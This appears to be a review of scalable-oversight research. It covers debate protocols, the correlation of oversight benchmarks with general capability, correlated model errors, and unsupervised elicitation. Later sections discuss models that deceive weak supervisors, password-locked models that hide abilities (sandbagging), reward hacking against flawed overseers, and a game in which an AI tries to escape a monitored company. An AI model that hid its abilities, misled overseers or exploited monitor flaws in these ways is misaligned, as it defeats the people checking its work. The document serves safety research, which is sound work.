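This version requires that if the chance of each human judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the chance of reaching the conclusion changes by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed then depends on K and not on the length of the argument. But with K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, raters would have to make millions of judgements about the disputed step. The protocol would need much smaller constants to be usable. A computer-checked version of the theorem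 uses different constants.

The larger restriction is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the model's calculation that people can check may be impossibly long, even if the calculation itself is short. Debaters would then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

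### Estimating which steps are doubtful

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way for Bob to win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they continue with that claim.

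In the prime-number example, Bob can give each of Alice's two statements a 50% chance. He knows that they cannot both be true, so he rejects her conclusion. To beat him, Alice would have to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, which would require locating the factor. She can't do this because the factor is too hard to find, which is also why her lie could not be exposed before. The researchers proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing power.

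Some correct arguments lose under this protocol. Suppose a correct argument depends on 100 independent steps. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 37%, and Alice may be unable to prove that 99% was too low. An honest prover can therefore count on winning only if it can support each step and its argument is stable, meaning that the conclusion does not change when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. If every efficient argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes debate less useful but does not let a false claim through.

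An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. The guarantee still holds only on average over questions, so a prover might get away with a rare lie.

Some theorists are trying to do without the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single prover convinces an efficient verifier. The protocols are for calculations that depend on outside judgements, such as those of people.

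### What the guarantees for debate require

The debate theorems cover dishonest models, including those with hidden aims, because they place no condition on a dishonest player's motives. However, they assume that the other player is honest and competent, which may not be true if both debaters are copies of one misaligned model.

The theory relies on competition to stop the copies from protecting each other's lies. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a debater that ignores its opponent's lie gives up reward. At an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy, exposing the lie should increase a debater's reward. A model that sacrificed reward to protect another copy would not be playing an equilibrium strategy, and the theorems do not show that training will reach an equilibrium. A safety case built on debate would have to establish that separately.

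People also have to judge the individual steps correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that the debate theorems define correctness by human judgement, so if raters share a mistaken belief, a debater can win by agreeing with it. They instead allow for human error in a protocol where one person questions one model, and prove a limit on how often the person will accept a false claim, whatever the model does. But this limit requires known bounds on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Those bounds may be available for checking a timetable against fixed records, but they are much harder to establish for judging whether an AI system is safe.

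The weak-to-strong theorems are about eliciting knowledge from a model that has no choice about what it reports, whereas the debate theorems explain how to catch a model that lies. Most debate experiments test little of the debate theory, because the debaters usually haven't been trained against each other and the judge gives an overall verdict instead of checking the one step in dispute. The theory also relies on narrowing a dispute over many rounds, but longer exchanges rarely helped when models were only prompted.

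The mathematics experiment trained a solver and a critic against each other and came closer to the conditions for equilibrium. But its judge was a language model that the solver learned to manipulate, whereas the theorems assume reliable judgements of individual steps. A more direct test would be to train a prover to produce obfuscated arguments and measure whether an estimator with similar computing power could still beat it.

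## Whether the scores rise simply because models get more capable

An oversight score can rise from one year's experiment to the next because the method improved or because the models became more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the second explanation in a wide range of safety benchmarks, including two that researchers use for scalable oversight. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in general capability as progress on safety.

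### The capability check

Their test works like this:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. These form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that every test had the same spread.
3. They found the table's first principal component. This is the set of weights, one for each test, that makes the models' weighted totals differ from each other as much as possible.
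4. They used each model's weighted total as its capability score.
5. They ranked the models by capability score and again by their scores on a safety benchmark, then calculated the rank correlation between the two orders.

For n models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n)

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 100% when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. The capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results on the 12 tests, which is a lot for a single number.

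The correlation with capability was 77.7% for GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 88.8% for QuALITY, the reading test used in many of the debate experiments. Scores on the two tests also correlated with the computing power used in training, at 77.2% and 91.6% respectively.

By comparison, the average correlation between any two of the 12 capability tests was 67.5%. GPQA and QuALITY therefore look at least as much like capability tests as those 12 do, although their correlations are higher partly because a combined score is less noisy than a single test. More capable models did worse on some other safety benchmarks. They were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, with a correlation of −66.8% between capability and the benchmark score, and they also tended to be less resistant to jailbreaks.

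Ren and colleagues concluded that many methods for scalable oversight "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". They said that current evaluations do not separate safety from general capability, in reply to the argument that such methods could be applied to distinct safety problems. Researchers have also run oversight experiments on MMLU and GSM8K, two of the 12 tests behind the capability score.

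### Scores and gains

Ren and colleagues calculated these correlations from models that answered the questions alone, without a debate or a judge. The correlations show that a more capable model will usually score higher on QuALITY without supervision, but they don't measure how much a supervision method adds.

Suppose a judge in one experiment scores 60% alone and 75% after reading a debate. Two years later, a better judge scores 80% alone and 85% after reading a debate between better debaters. Accuracy with debate has risen by ten points, but the gain from debate has fallen from 15 points to 5. Someone who looked only at the final scores would think debate was working better.

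Gains in percentage points can also mislead, because a judge who is already right 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points. Measuring the share of errors that debate removes accounts for this. In the example, that share falls from 37.5% (15 of 40) to 25% (5 of 20), so debate helps less by either measure. If the second judge had reached 88%, the gain would still have been smaller in points, but debate would have removed a larger share of the errors, 40% (8 of 20).

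The experiment also partly requires a high correlation with capability, because the strong model has to be better at the questions than the judge for there to be anything to supervise. It would have no such lead on a test where capability made no difference.

Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction for calibration. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so they consider it misleading for comparing the calibration of different models. But they accept that it may work for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. GPQA and QuALITY could likewise be useful for comparing oversight methods if the models stay the same.

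Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to this. Early work on how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures proposed scores that controlled for capability, but later work drifted towards scores that did not. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer metrics that remove the effect of capability by design. Performance gap recovered (PGR) partly does this because it measures the student against its supervisor and the ceiling, but it still varied with the student's size in the experiments by Burns and colleagues.

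### Objections and replies

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post summarising the work, drew several objections from readers. One commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation does not show how much a score changes. If 26 models scored between 70.0% and 70.5% on a test, in exact order of capability, the rank correlation would be 100%, but nobody could pass off a better model as a safety advance, because the score would barely move. The slope directly measures how much the score rises as capability rises.

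Speaking only for himself, adamk agreed that this was a more natural way to put it. He said he and his co-authors had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark. If scores vary little between models, a method designed for safety will usually stand out, even when the correlation is high.

Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Later models are more capable and have probably also had more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with particular safety measures. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk replied that the correlations depend on the choice of models and are not evidence of a cause. He called them a starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models improve, and thought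 they made most sense among models developed in similar ways.

The objection about safety training is strong for benchmarks of jailbreaks or dangerous knowledge, which developers train models to handle. It is weaker for GPQA and QuALITY, since safety training is unlikely to make a model better at physics or at reading a long story.

However, the result can depend heavily on which models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues ran a similar check on benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026). In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Among the first nine models tested, the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score. With 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16.

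The result also depended on the choice of score. For the same 20 models and records, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising harmless and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. More capable models were better at recognising unsafe records but hardly better at recognising harmless ones. A capability check on a judge's overall accuracy could hide the same kind of difference.

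Ren and colleagues used 26 models, and a correlation as high as 88.8% is unlikely to be a chance result of their choice of models. But those models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all much less capable than the models of 2026.

### Oversight as the ability gap widens

A strong model has usually improved more than its supervisor, so better models don't automatically make supervision easier. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as that gap grows. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, Houdini.

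In Debate, the Guard is the judge and the debaters are Houdinis. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. If one model leads another by 400 points there, people are expected to prefer its reply about 91% of the time.

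They then fitted lines to show how skill in each role rose with general ability, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed. The estimates allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each give a 73% chance overall. For each game, they chose the number of steps with the highest overall chance of success.

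| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Effect of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both improve, Guards faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both improve, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level |

At a 400-point gap, debate is less than two percentage points better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. Debate still has by far the highest success rate, but a random Guard would almost never win the other games. Engels and colleagues estimate that success falls further as the gap widens.

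These are predictions from fitted lines, and at least one is hard to reconcile with the game results. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won no more than about half the time against the weakest Guards, yet the Guard's estimated chance of winning is 10%. The researchers assumed that the lines continue without levelling off, so the estimate may depend on gaps wider than any they tested.

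Stronger Houdinis in that game succeeded more often because they were better programmers. They were more likely to produce a flawed program that still passed its tests, but they were no better at hiding the flaw. Once a program had passed, the Guard was just as likely to notice the flaw as it was with a weaker Houdini.

In Debate, something similar may explain why stronger Guards did better. The main results come from TruthfulQA, a test on popular misconceptions, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on it correlated 81.2% with capability. A stronger judge will know more of the answers before the debate begins. The line for Guards plots how often judges are right, not how much the debate helped them, so it cannot separate better judging from better knowledge. Judges also improved with capability on QuALITY and a logic test, but hardly at all on a set of yes-or-no questions.

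*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also reports worse results in weak-to-strong training when the gap between supervisor and student is wider. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But the larger supervisor probably also gave better labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

### Models that make the same mistakes

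Supervision by another model is most useful when the two models make different mistakes. A critic that makes the same mistake as the proposer will not flag it, and a student that already shares its supervisor's errors cannot correct them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how the overlap in models' mistakes changes as models improve.

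They could not just count how often two models agree, because two very accurate models agree on most questions by being right. They started from an existing measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

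They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern using a different measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also warns that better models may favor some wrong answers because those answers are closer to the truth.

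Similarity between models also affects judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

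Adding judges helps less than it seems to when they share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

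Debate experiments with panels of judges fit this pattern. When Carro and colleagues let seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate they had read, the copies' accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. When the seven judges were a mix of models, accuracy rose after discussion from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Goel and colleagues also tested weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language datasets. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). This was partly because supervisors that differed more from the student also tended to have a larger lead in accuracy. After the researchers controlled for that lead, the correlation was −0.35.

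The "strong" students in this experiment were larger than their supervisors but less accurate at first, because the supervisors had already trained on the tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels (strong ceiling) | 86.3% |

PGR is therefore about 46%. The students also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that passed from the supervisor to the student, though some of these correct answers must be luck. If they are right, a weak-to-strong score partly measures what the student learned from the supervisor, not just what it already knew, and the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit.

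If models' errors continue to become more alike, supervision by other models could become less useful even as scores rise, because a second model would catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

### A fair test

To find out whether an oversight method does more than benefit from better models, researchers could do the following:

1. Choose a strong model, a judge and a set of questions, and keep them fixed.
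2. Measure how well the judge and the strong model each do alone, giving them as much time to reason as the oversight method uses.
3. Run each oversight method on the same questions and subtract the best score from the previous step.
4. Repeat this with many pairs of models, from weak to strong.
5. Measure each model's capability on separate tests, and check whether capability alone predicts the gain.

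The second step can turn a gain into a loss. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, judges using disagreement resolution were 42.5 points more accurate than they were alone, but 2.5 points less accurate than the better of the two strong models.

Both comparisons are worth reporting. The first shows how much the judge benefited from help, and the second shows whether supervision was better than just believing the strong model, although a supervisor who suspects that model of lying could not safely believe it.

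Carro and colleagues used nearly this design to study debate. They paired the same debater with several judges and recorded each judge's answers before and after the debate. They also repeated the experiment after instructing half the judges to hold a false belief about the topic, which brought every model's initial accuracy close to 50%.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points | Change with instructed beliefs |
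|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | +9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | +7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.5 | +1.0 |

Without instructed beliefs, the judges' scores before the debate have a rank correlation of 0.7 with their scores after it, but 0 with their improvement. The judges who knew most beforehand mostly scored highest afterwards, as Ren and colleagues would expect, but they did not gain the most from debate. Five judges are far too few to establish this pattern, and only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. With instructed beliefs, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly.

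Initial accuracy is also a poor measure of capability here, because it is used to calculate the gain. A judge who happens to guess well before the debate will seem to improve less. The fifth step therefore needs separate tests.

The relationship between a judge's capability and its gain from debate may not be a straight line, either. Debate did not significantly help any of three small open models, and the accuracy of one, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Very weak judges may be unable to follow a debate, while very strong ones have few errors left to correct. In the mathematics training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a rebuttal helped a judge that they had deliberately weakened but not the ordinary one. If judges in the middle gain most, a rank correlation could be close to zero even though capability largely determined the gain, so researchers would need to plot the gains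 as well.

A single model's capability may also be the wrong thing to measure. The explanation Elasky and colleagues propose depends partly on how much more capable the critic is than the judge. In weak-to-strong training, Goel and colleagues found that the similarity of the two models' mistakes helped predict the gain even after they controlled for accuracy. Their analysis is a partial example of the fifth step, with enough model pairs and datasets to compare two explanations.

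Debate experiments have used far fewer pairs, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest how many a convincing test would need. They found what looked like a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, about a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.6 or more.

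## Tests with misleading data and strong models that hold back or deceive

Even if they controlled for capability, these experiments would be easier than real supervision, because most of the datasets contain nothing that would mislead a model. Most of the strong models also try to answer correctly, or defend a wrong answer only because an experimenter assigned it. Other researchers have built harder tests that use misleading data, models trained to hide an ability, or rewards for exploiting a supervisor's mistakes.

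### Labels without a supervisor

Unsupervised elicitation does without the weak supervisor and has the strong model label its own training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that are easy to predict from one another. Their method works like this:

1. Pick a few examples, usually eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example and have the model predict its label from the examples labelled so far.
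3. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true.
4. Score the whole set of labels. Keep the new label if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.
6. Fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The score is

score = α × (sum of log p(label, given all the other labels)) − number of contradictions

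where α sets how much predictability counts. Suppose each of four labels has a probability of 0.9 given the other three. The logarithms add up to −0.42. With probabilities of 0.6 they would add up to −2.04, so the search prefers the first set. The correct answers appear nowhere in the formula. The method finds them only if correctness is the pattern that makes the labels easiest to predict.

On standard tests it usually was. The researchers used Llama 3 base models, and found these accuracies:

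| Task | Model asked directly | With the method's labels | With reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | about 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting popular misconceptions | about 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Picking the better chat reply | about 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | about 65% | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

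On the mathematics and misconceptions tasks, the method closed more than 95% of the gap between asking the model directly and using correct labels. The researchers included the gender task because models are much better at it than people, who were right only 60% of the time.

They also used the method to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about the same as an assistant trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and code. Another reward model produced the scores, so they don't directly show what people would think of the two assistants. An earlier announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 did better than its human-supervised counterpart.

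Wen and colleagues also designed a task the method should fail. They built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) showed that the standard tests are not very demanding. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking directly and giving many correctly labelled examples. Random labels don't indicate which answers are right, but the examples show the model the task and the answer format. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

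They also found problems with the original results. The prompts ended in a stray space, which may have made the model look worse when asked directly. On the misconceptions test, the rule against contradictions relied on the answer key, because it forced answers to the same question to share a label whenever the key labeled them the same. A model certain that one answer was false could therefore get several others right without knowing anything about them. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the chat data, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, so stopping at the peak would have required correct labels.

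With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues think larger training runs teach the model something new, which unsupervised methods can't do. If they are right, the strong ceiling in the smaller experiments was low.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It argues that this search, debate and repeated self-labelling all optimise, at least approximately, the probability that the model assigns to its whole set of answers taken together. The paper proves that this improves accuracy when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data well. The result does not guarantee better answers to a question that the pretrained model strongly associates with a false belief.

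### Three kinds of misleading data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets around this concern. They tested unsupervised methods and easy-to-hard methods, which train a model on easy questions with known answers and hope that it will generalise to hard ones. They studied three challenges:

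- Salient non-truth features. The data contain some other pattern that the model notices more readily than truth, such as a statement's political leaning.
- Imbalanced training sets. Nearly all the examples are of one kind, as they would be for a monitor that sees thousands of harmless programs and hardly any malicious ones.
- Impossible tasks. Some questions have no answer that the model could know, so the method ought to report low confidence.

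For the first challenge, the researchers took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and added a distraction unrelated to which one was correct. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with a randomly chosen answer, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

They also used politicians' statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions combined many simple classifiers of the model's internal activity. Those combinations also failed on comments from news sites. Even when the prompt asked only whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked whether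 it was toxic at least about as well as whether it was explicit.

The second challenge used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard method scored above 0.75. It had learned from comparisons of numbers and never used the imbalanced data, and it scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 with the 8B model. Imbalance did not always lower scores on mathematics, where two unsupervised methods did at least about as well when every training example was wrong as they did with balanced data. This surprised the researchers. The same two methods did clearly worse when every example was right.

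The third challenge mixed mathematics problems with political opinions. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics. A method that treated both kinds of question alike would get 50%, and one that stayed neutral on every political opinion would get close to 100%. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method got below 60%, including some that were good at the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team's March 2026 summary, reports that one method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

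No technique did reliably well on all three challenges. The two hopes in the title were combining several unsupervised predictors and mixing unsupervised with easy-to-hard training, and both helped only some of the time. The results may overstate how well the unsupervised classifiers work, because the researchers used known answers to decide which end of each classifier's scale meant "true".

The tests were limited to fairly small Llama models that answered immediately, and a stronger model that reasoned first might confuse truth and political leaning less often. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. They also replaced the search by Wen and colleagues with a method that needed less compute and had given labels of similar accuracy. Some of the best methods from the automated study of April 2026 also reward consistent answers, so they could have the same weakness.

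None of these failures involves a model that deliberately holds back or deceives. Canavan and colleagues leave scheming models to other work, but they warn that unsupervised methods can fail without anyone noticing, because people would use them on questions where nobody has answers to check against.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

An average score also doesn't show which cases a student gets wrong. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) looked for "weak-to-strong deception", in which a strong model behaves well on cases its supervisor understands and badly on cases the supervisor doesn't.

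Their main task was to pick the less harmful of two replies. They trained one student on a weak supervisor's labels alone, and another on the same labels plus a conflicting goal. In one version, the conflicting goal was a direct reward for harmful choices. In another, it was extra training on which replies were helpful. They then looked at the questions that the first student got right and the second got wrong:

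deception score = lost answers that the strong model knows and the supervisor doesn't ÷ all lost answers

A model "knows" an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives that answer a probability above 0.75.

They report such losses in almost all their experiments, which used models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. They also report higher scores when the capability gap between student and supervisor was wider. Training a model of intermediate size first, and having it supervise the strong one, helped somewhat.

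The score alone doesn't show that a student directs its errors at questions the supervisor is unsure about. Suppose the supervisor is unsure about 40% of questions and the lost answers fall at random. If the student can answer half of those questions, the expected score is 0.2. If a more capable student can answer three-quarters of them, the expected score is 0.3. The score therefore rises with the capability gap even if the student's behavior doesn't change.

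When the student is rewarded directly for harm, the training formula also pushes its errors towards examples where the supervisor is weak. The reward has half the weight of the supervisor's label and applies only when the student already leans towards the harmful reply. For a single example, the two pressures balance when the student's probability for the right reply equals the supervisor's divided by 1.5. If the supervisor's probability is 0.6, the balance is at 0.4 and the student stays wrong. If it is 0.9, the balance is at 0.6, so the student crosses to the right answer and the reward for harm stops. The dividing line is a supervisor probability of 0.75, which is also the threshold for counting an example as known to the supervisor. The researchers also found the effect in the version with helpfulness data, which this arithmetic doesn't explain.

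*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a simpler measure, blind-spot deception, which is the share of the student's errors on which the student is confident and the supervisor is unsure. In the main results, an error counted if the student gave the right reply a probability below 0.25 and the supervisor gave it a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one on two preference datasets, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning at each stage.

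| Supervisor's training, then student's | PKU-SafeRLHF data | HH-RLHF data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

The supervisor's training therefore changed where the student's confident errors fell, but not in the same direction on both datasets. Across the eight combinations, the measure was higher when the student's confidence varied more (a rank correlation of 0.93), and Osooli and colleagues suggest this variation as a possible early warning. They call this exploratory and say the measure does not prove strategic intent.

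A more basic reason for caution is that the students were wrong on 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs, so even the best was barely better than guessing. A student with so little ability at the task is a poor example of a strong model that knows the answer and conceals it.

The 45.7% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In one table, that student's confidence has a mean of 0.502 and a standard deviation of 0.117. With those values, at most about 13% of the scores can be below 0.2, but the paper's error counts imply that at least 17% are. Averaging over three training runs might explain the mismatch, or one of the tables may contain a mistake.

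### Models trained to hide an ability

With these measures, researchers infer what a model knows from its confidence. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, could be much surer of what their models could do, because they hid the ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then trained the models further without the password and measured how much of the ability came back, relative to the score with the password.

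Training on good demonstrations recovered nearly all of the hidden performance on most tasks. For programming and mathematics, a single worked answer was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

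Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. When the training answers came from Llama 7B and were often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password, regardless of the number of examples. This setup is close to weak-to-strong training on a model that is holding back. An experimenter who knew only that the student had beaten its supervisor could have mistaken the result for a success.

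The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where people can recognise a good answer but can't demonstrate one. This recovered most of the locked model's ability in programming and code review, provided its visible performance was good enough to start from. In mathematics, a model that imitated a very weak one produced too few correct answers for training to reinforce.

These results are fairly reassuring about the strong ceiling in performance gap recovered (PGR), because good labels would probably bring out most of the ability of models like these. They are less reassuring about supervision without good labels. Slides for *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* similarly describe the results as moderate evidence against successful underperformance where good demonstrations exist, and weaker evidence where people can only judge the output.

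### An added incentive to exploit the overseer

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tests a model that is rewarded for misleading its overseer, whereas a password-locked model gets no reward for staying locked. The paper uses a simplified version of the party game Codenames, in which one player gives a clue and the other guesses words related to it. The clue should lead the guesser to as many of the six good words as possible before they pick one of the four bad ones.

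Llama 2 7B learned to give the clues by reinforcement learning, and a fixed program did the guessing. The overseer was also a program, so the researchers could give it exact flaws. One version skipped two good words, another overlooked two bad words, and a third underestimated how closely two bad words matched the clue. They compared three procedures:

- In the basic procedure, the overseer estimates the clue's score alone.
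- In consultancy, the model also lists the words that its clue is meant to suggest, and the overseer decides whether the guesser would pick them all. This is a form of open consultancy.
- In the critique procedure, a second model points out bad words that the guesser might pick first.

Some training runs added an incentive to get a high score from the flawed overseer and a low score from a flawless overseer. The table shows the average number of good words guessed without and with the incentive.

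| Overseer | Basic | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3.29 → 3.29 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Skips good words | 3.06 → 2.71 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Overlooks bad words | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Underestimates bad words | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

When the overseer overlooked bad words in the basic procedure, the incentive lowered the true score by 38%, from 2.78 to 1.73. The overseer's own estimate fell by only 5%, from 4.22 to 4.00, so an overseer who relied on it would hardly have noticed the drop. An experiment without the incentive would have made this flaw look much less serious.

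Critiques protected the overseer who overlooked bad words, because the critic pointed them out. The researchers note that the code guaranteed this protection, so it is more of a demonstration than a discovery. Neither consultancy nor critiques corrected the overseer who underestimated bad words. A critic can point out a problem, but the overseer still has to judge how serious it is.

The language model's score under consultancy fell only to 2.35, which suggests that consultancy partly protected against an overseer who overlooks bad words. It gave no such protection when the researchers replaced the language model with a program that tried several random clues and kept the one with the highest reward. With the incentive, the program's true score was 1.09 under consultancy and 1.12 under the basic procedure. The language model had probably not learned to exploit the flaw as well as the program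 did. The program may have had an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers suspect that it exploited noise in the guesser.

The study credits Redwood Research with the idea for the incentive. Related proposals would rate an oversight method by how well it works against models built to beat it.

### Constructed misbehaviour as a stand-in

Researchers build misbehaving models so that they can measure what went wrong. They can use the password to see how much ability a locked model is withholding, and they can measure how far the clue-giver has misled the flawed overseer by comparing it with the flawless one. A model that became misaligned during ordinary training would have no password, so a researcher who failed to elicit an ability might conclude that the model lacked it.

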